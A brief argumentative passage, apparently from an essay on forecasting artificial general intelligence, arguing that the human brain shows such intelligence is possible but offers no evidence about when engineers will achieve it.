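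The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that people can find a design that works. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human ones. Engineers may find a much shorter route, but the brain is not evidence that they will find it by any particular date. It was equally good evidence that general intelligence was possible in 1500, when nobody could have built a pocket calculator.
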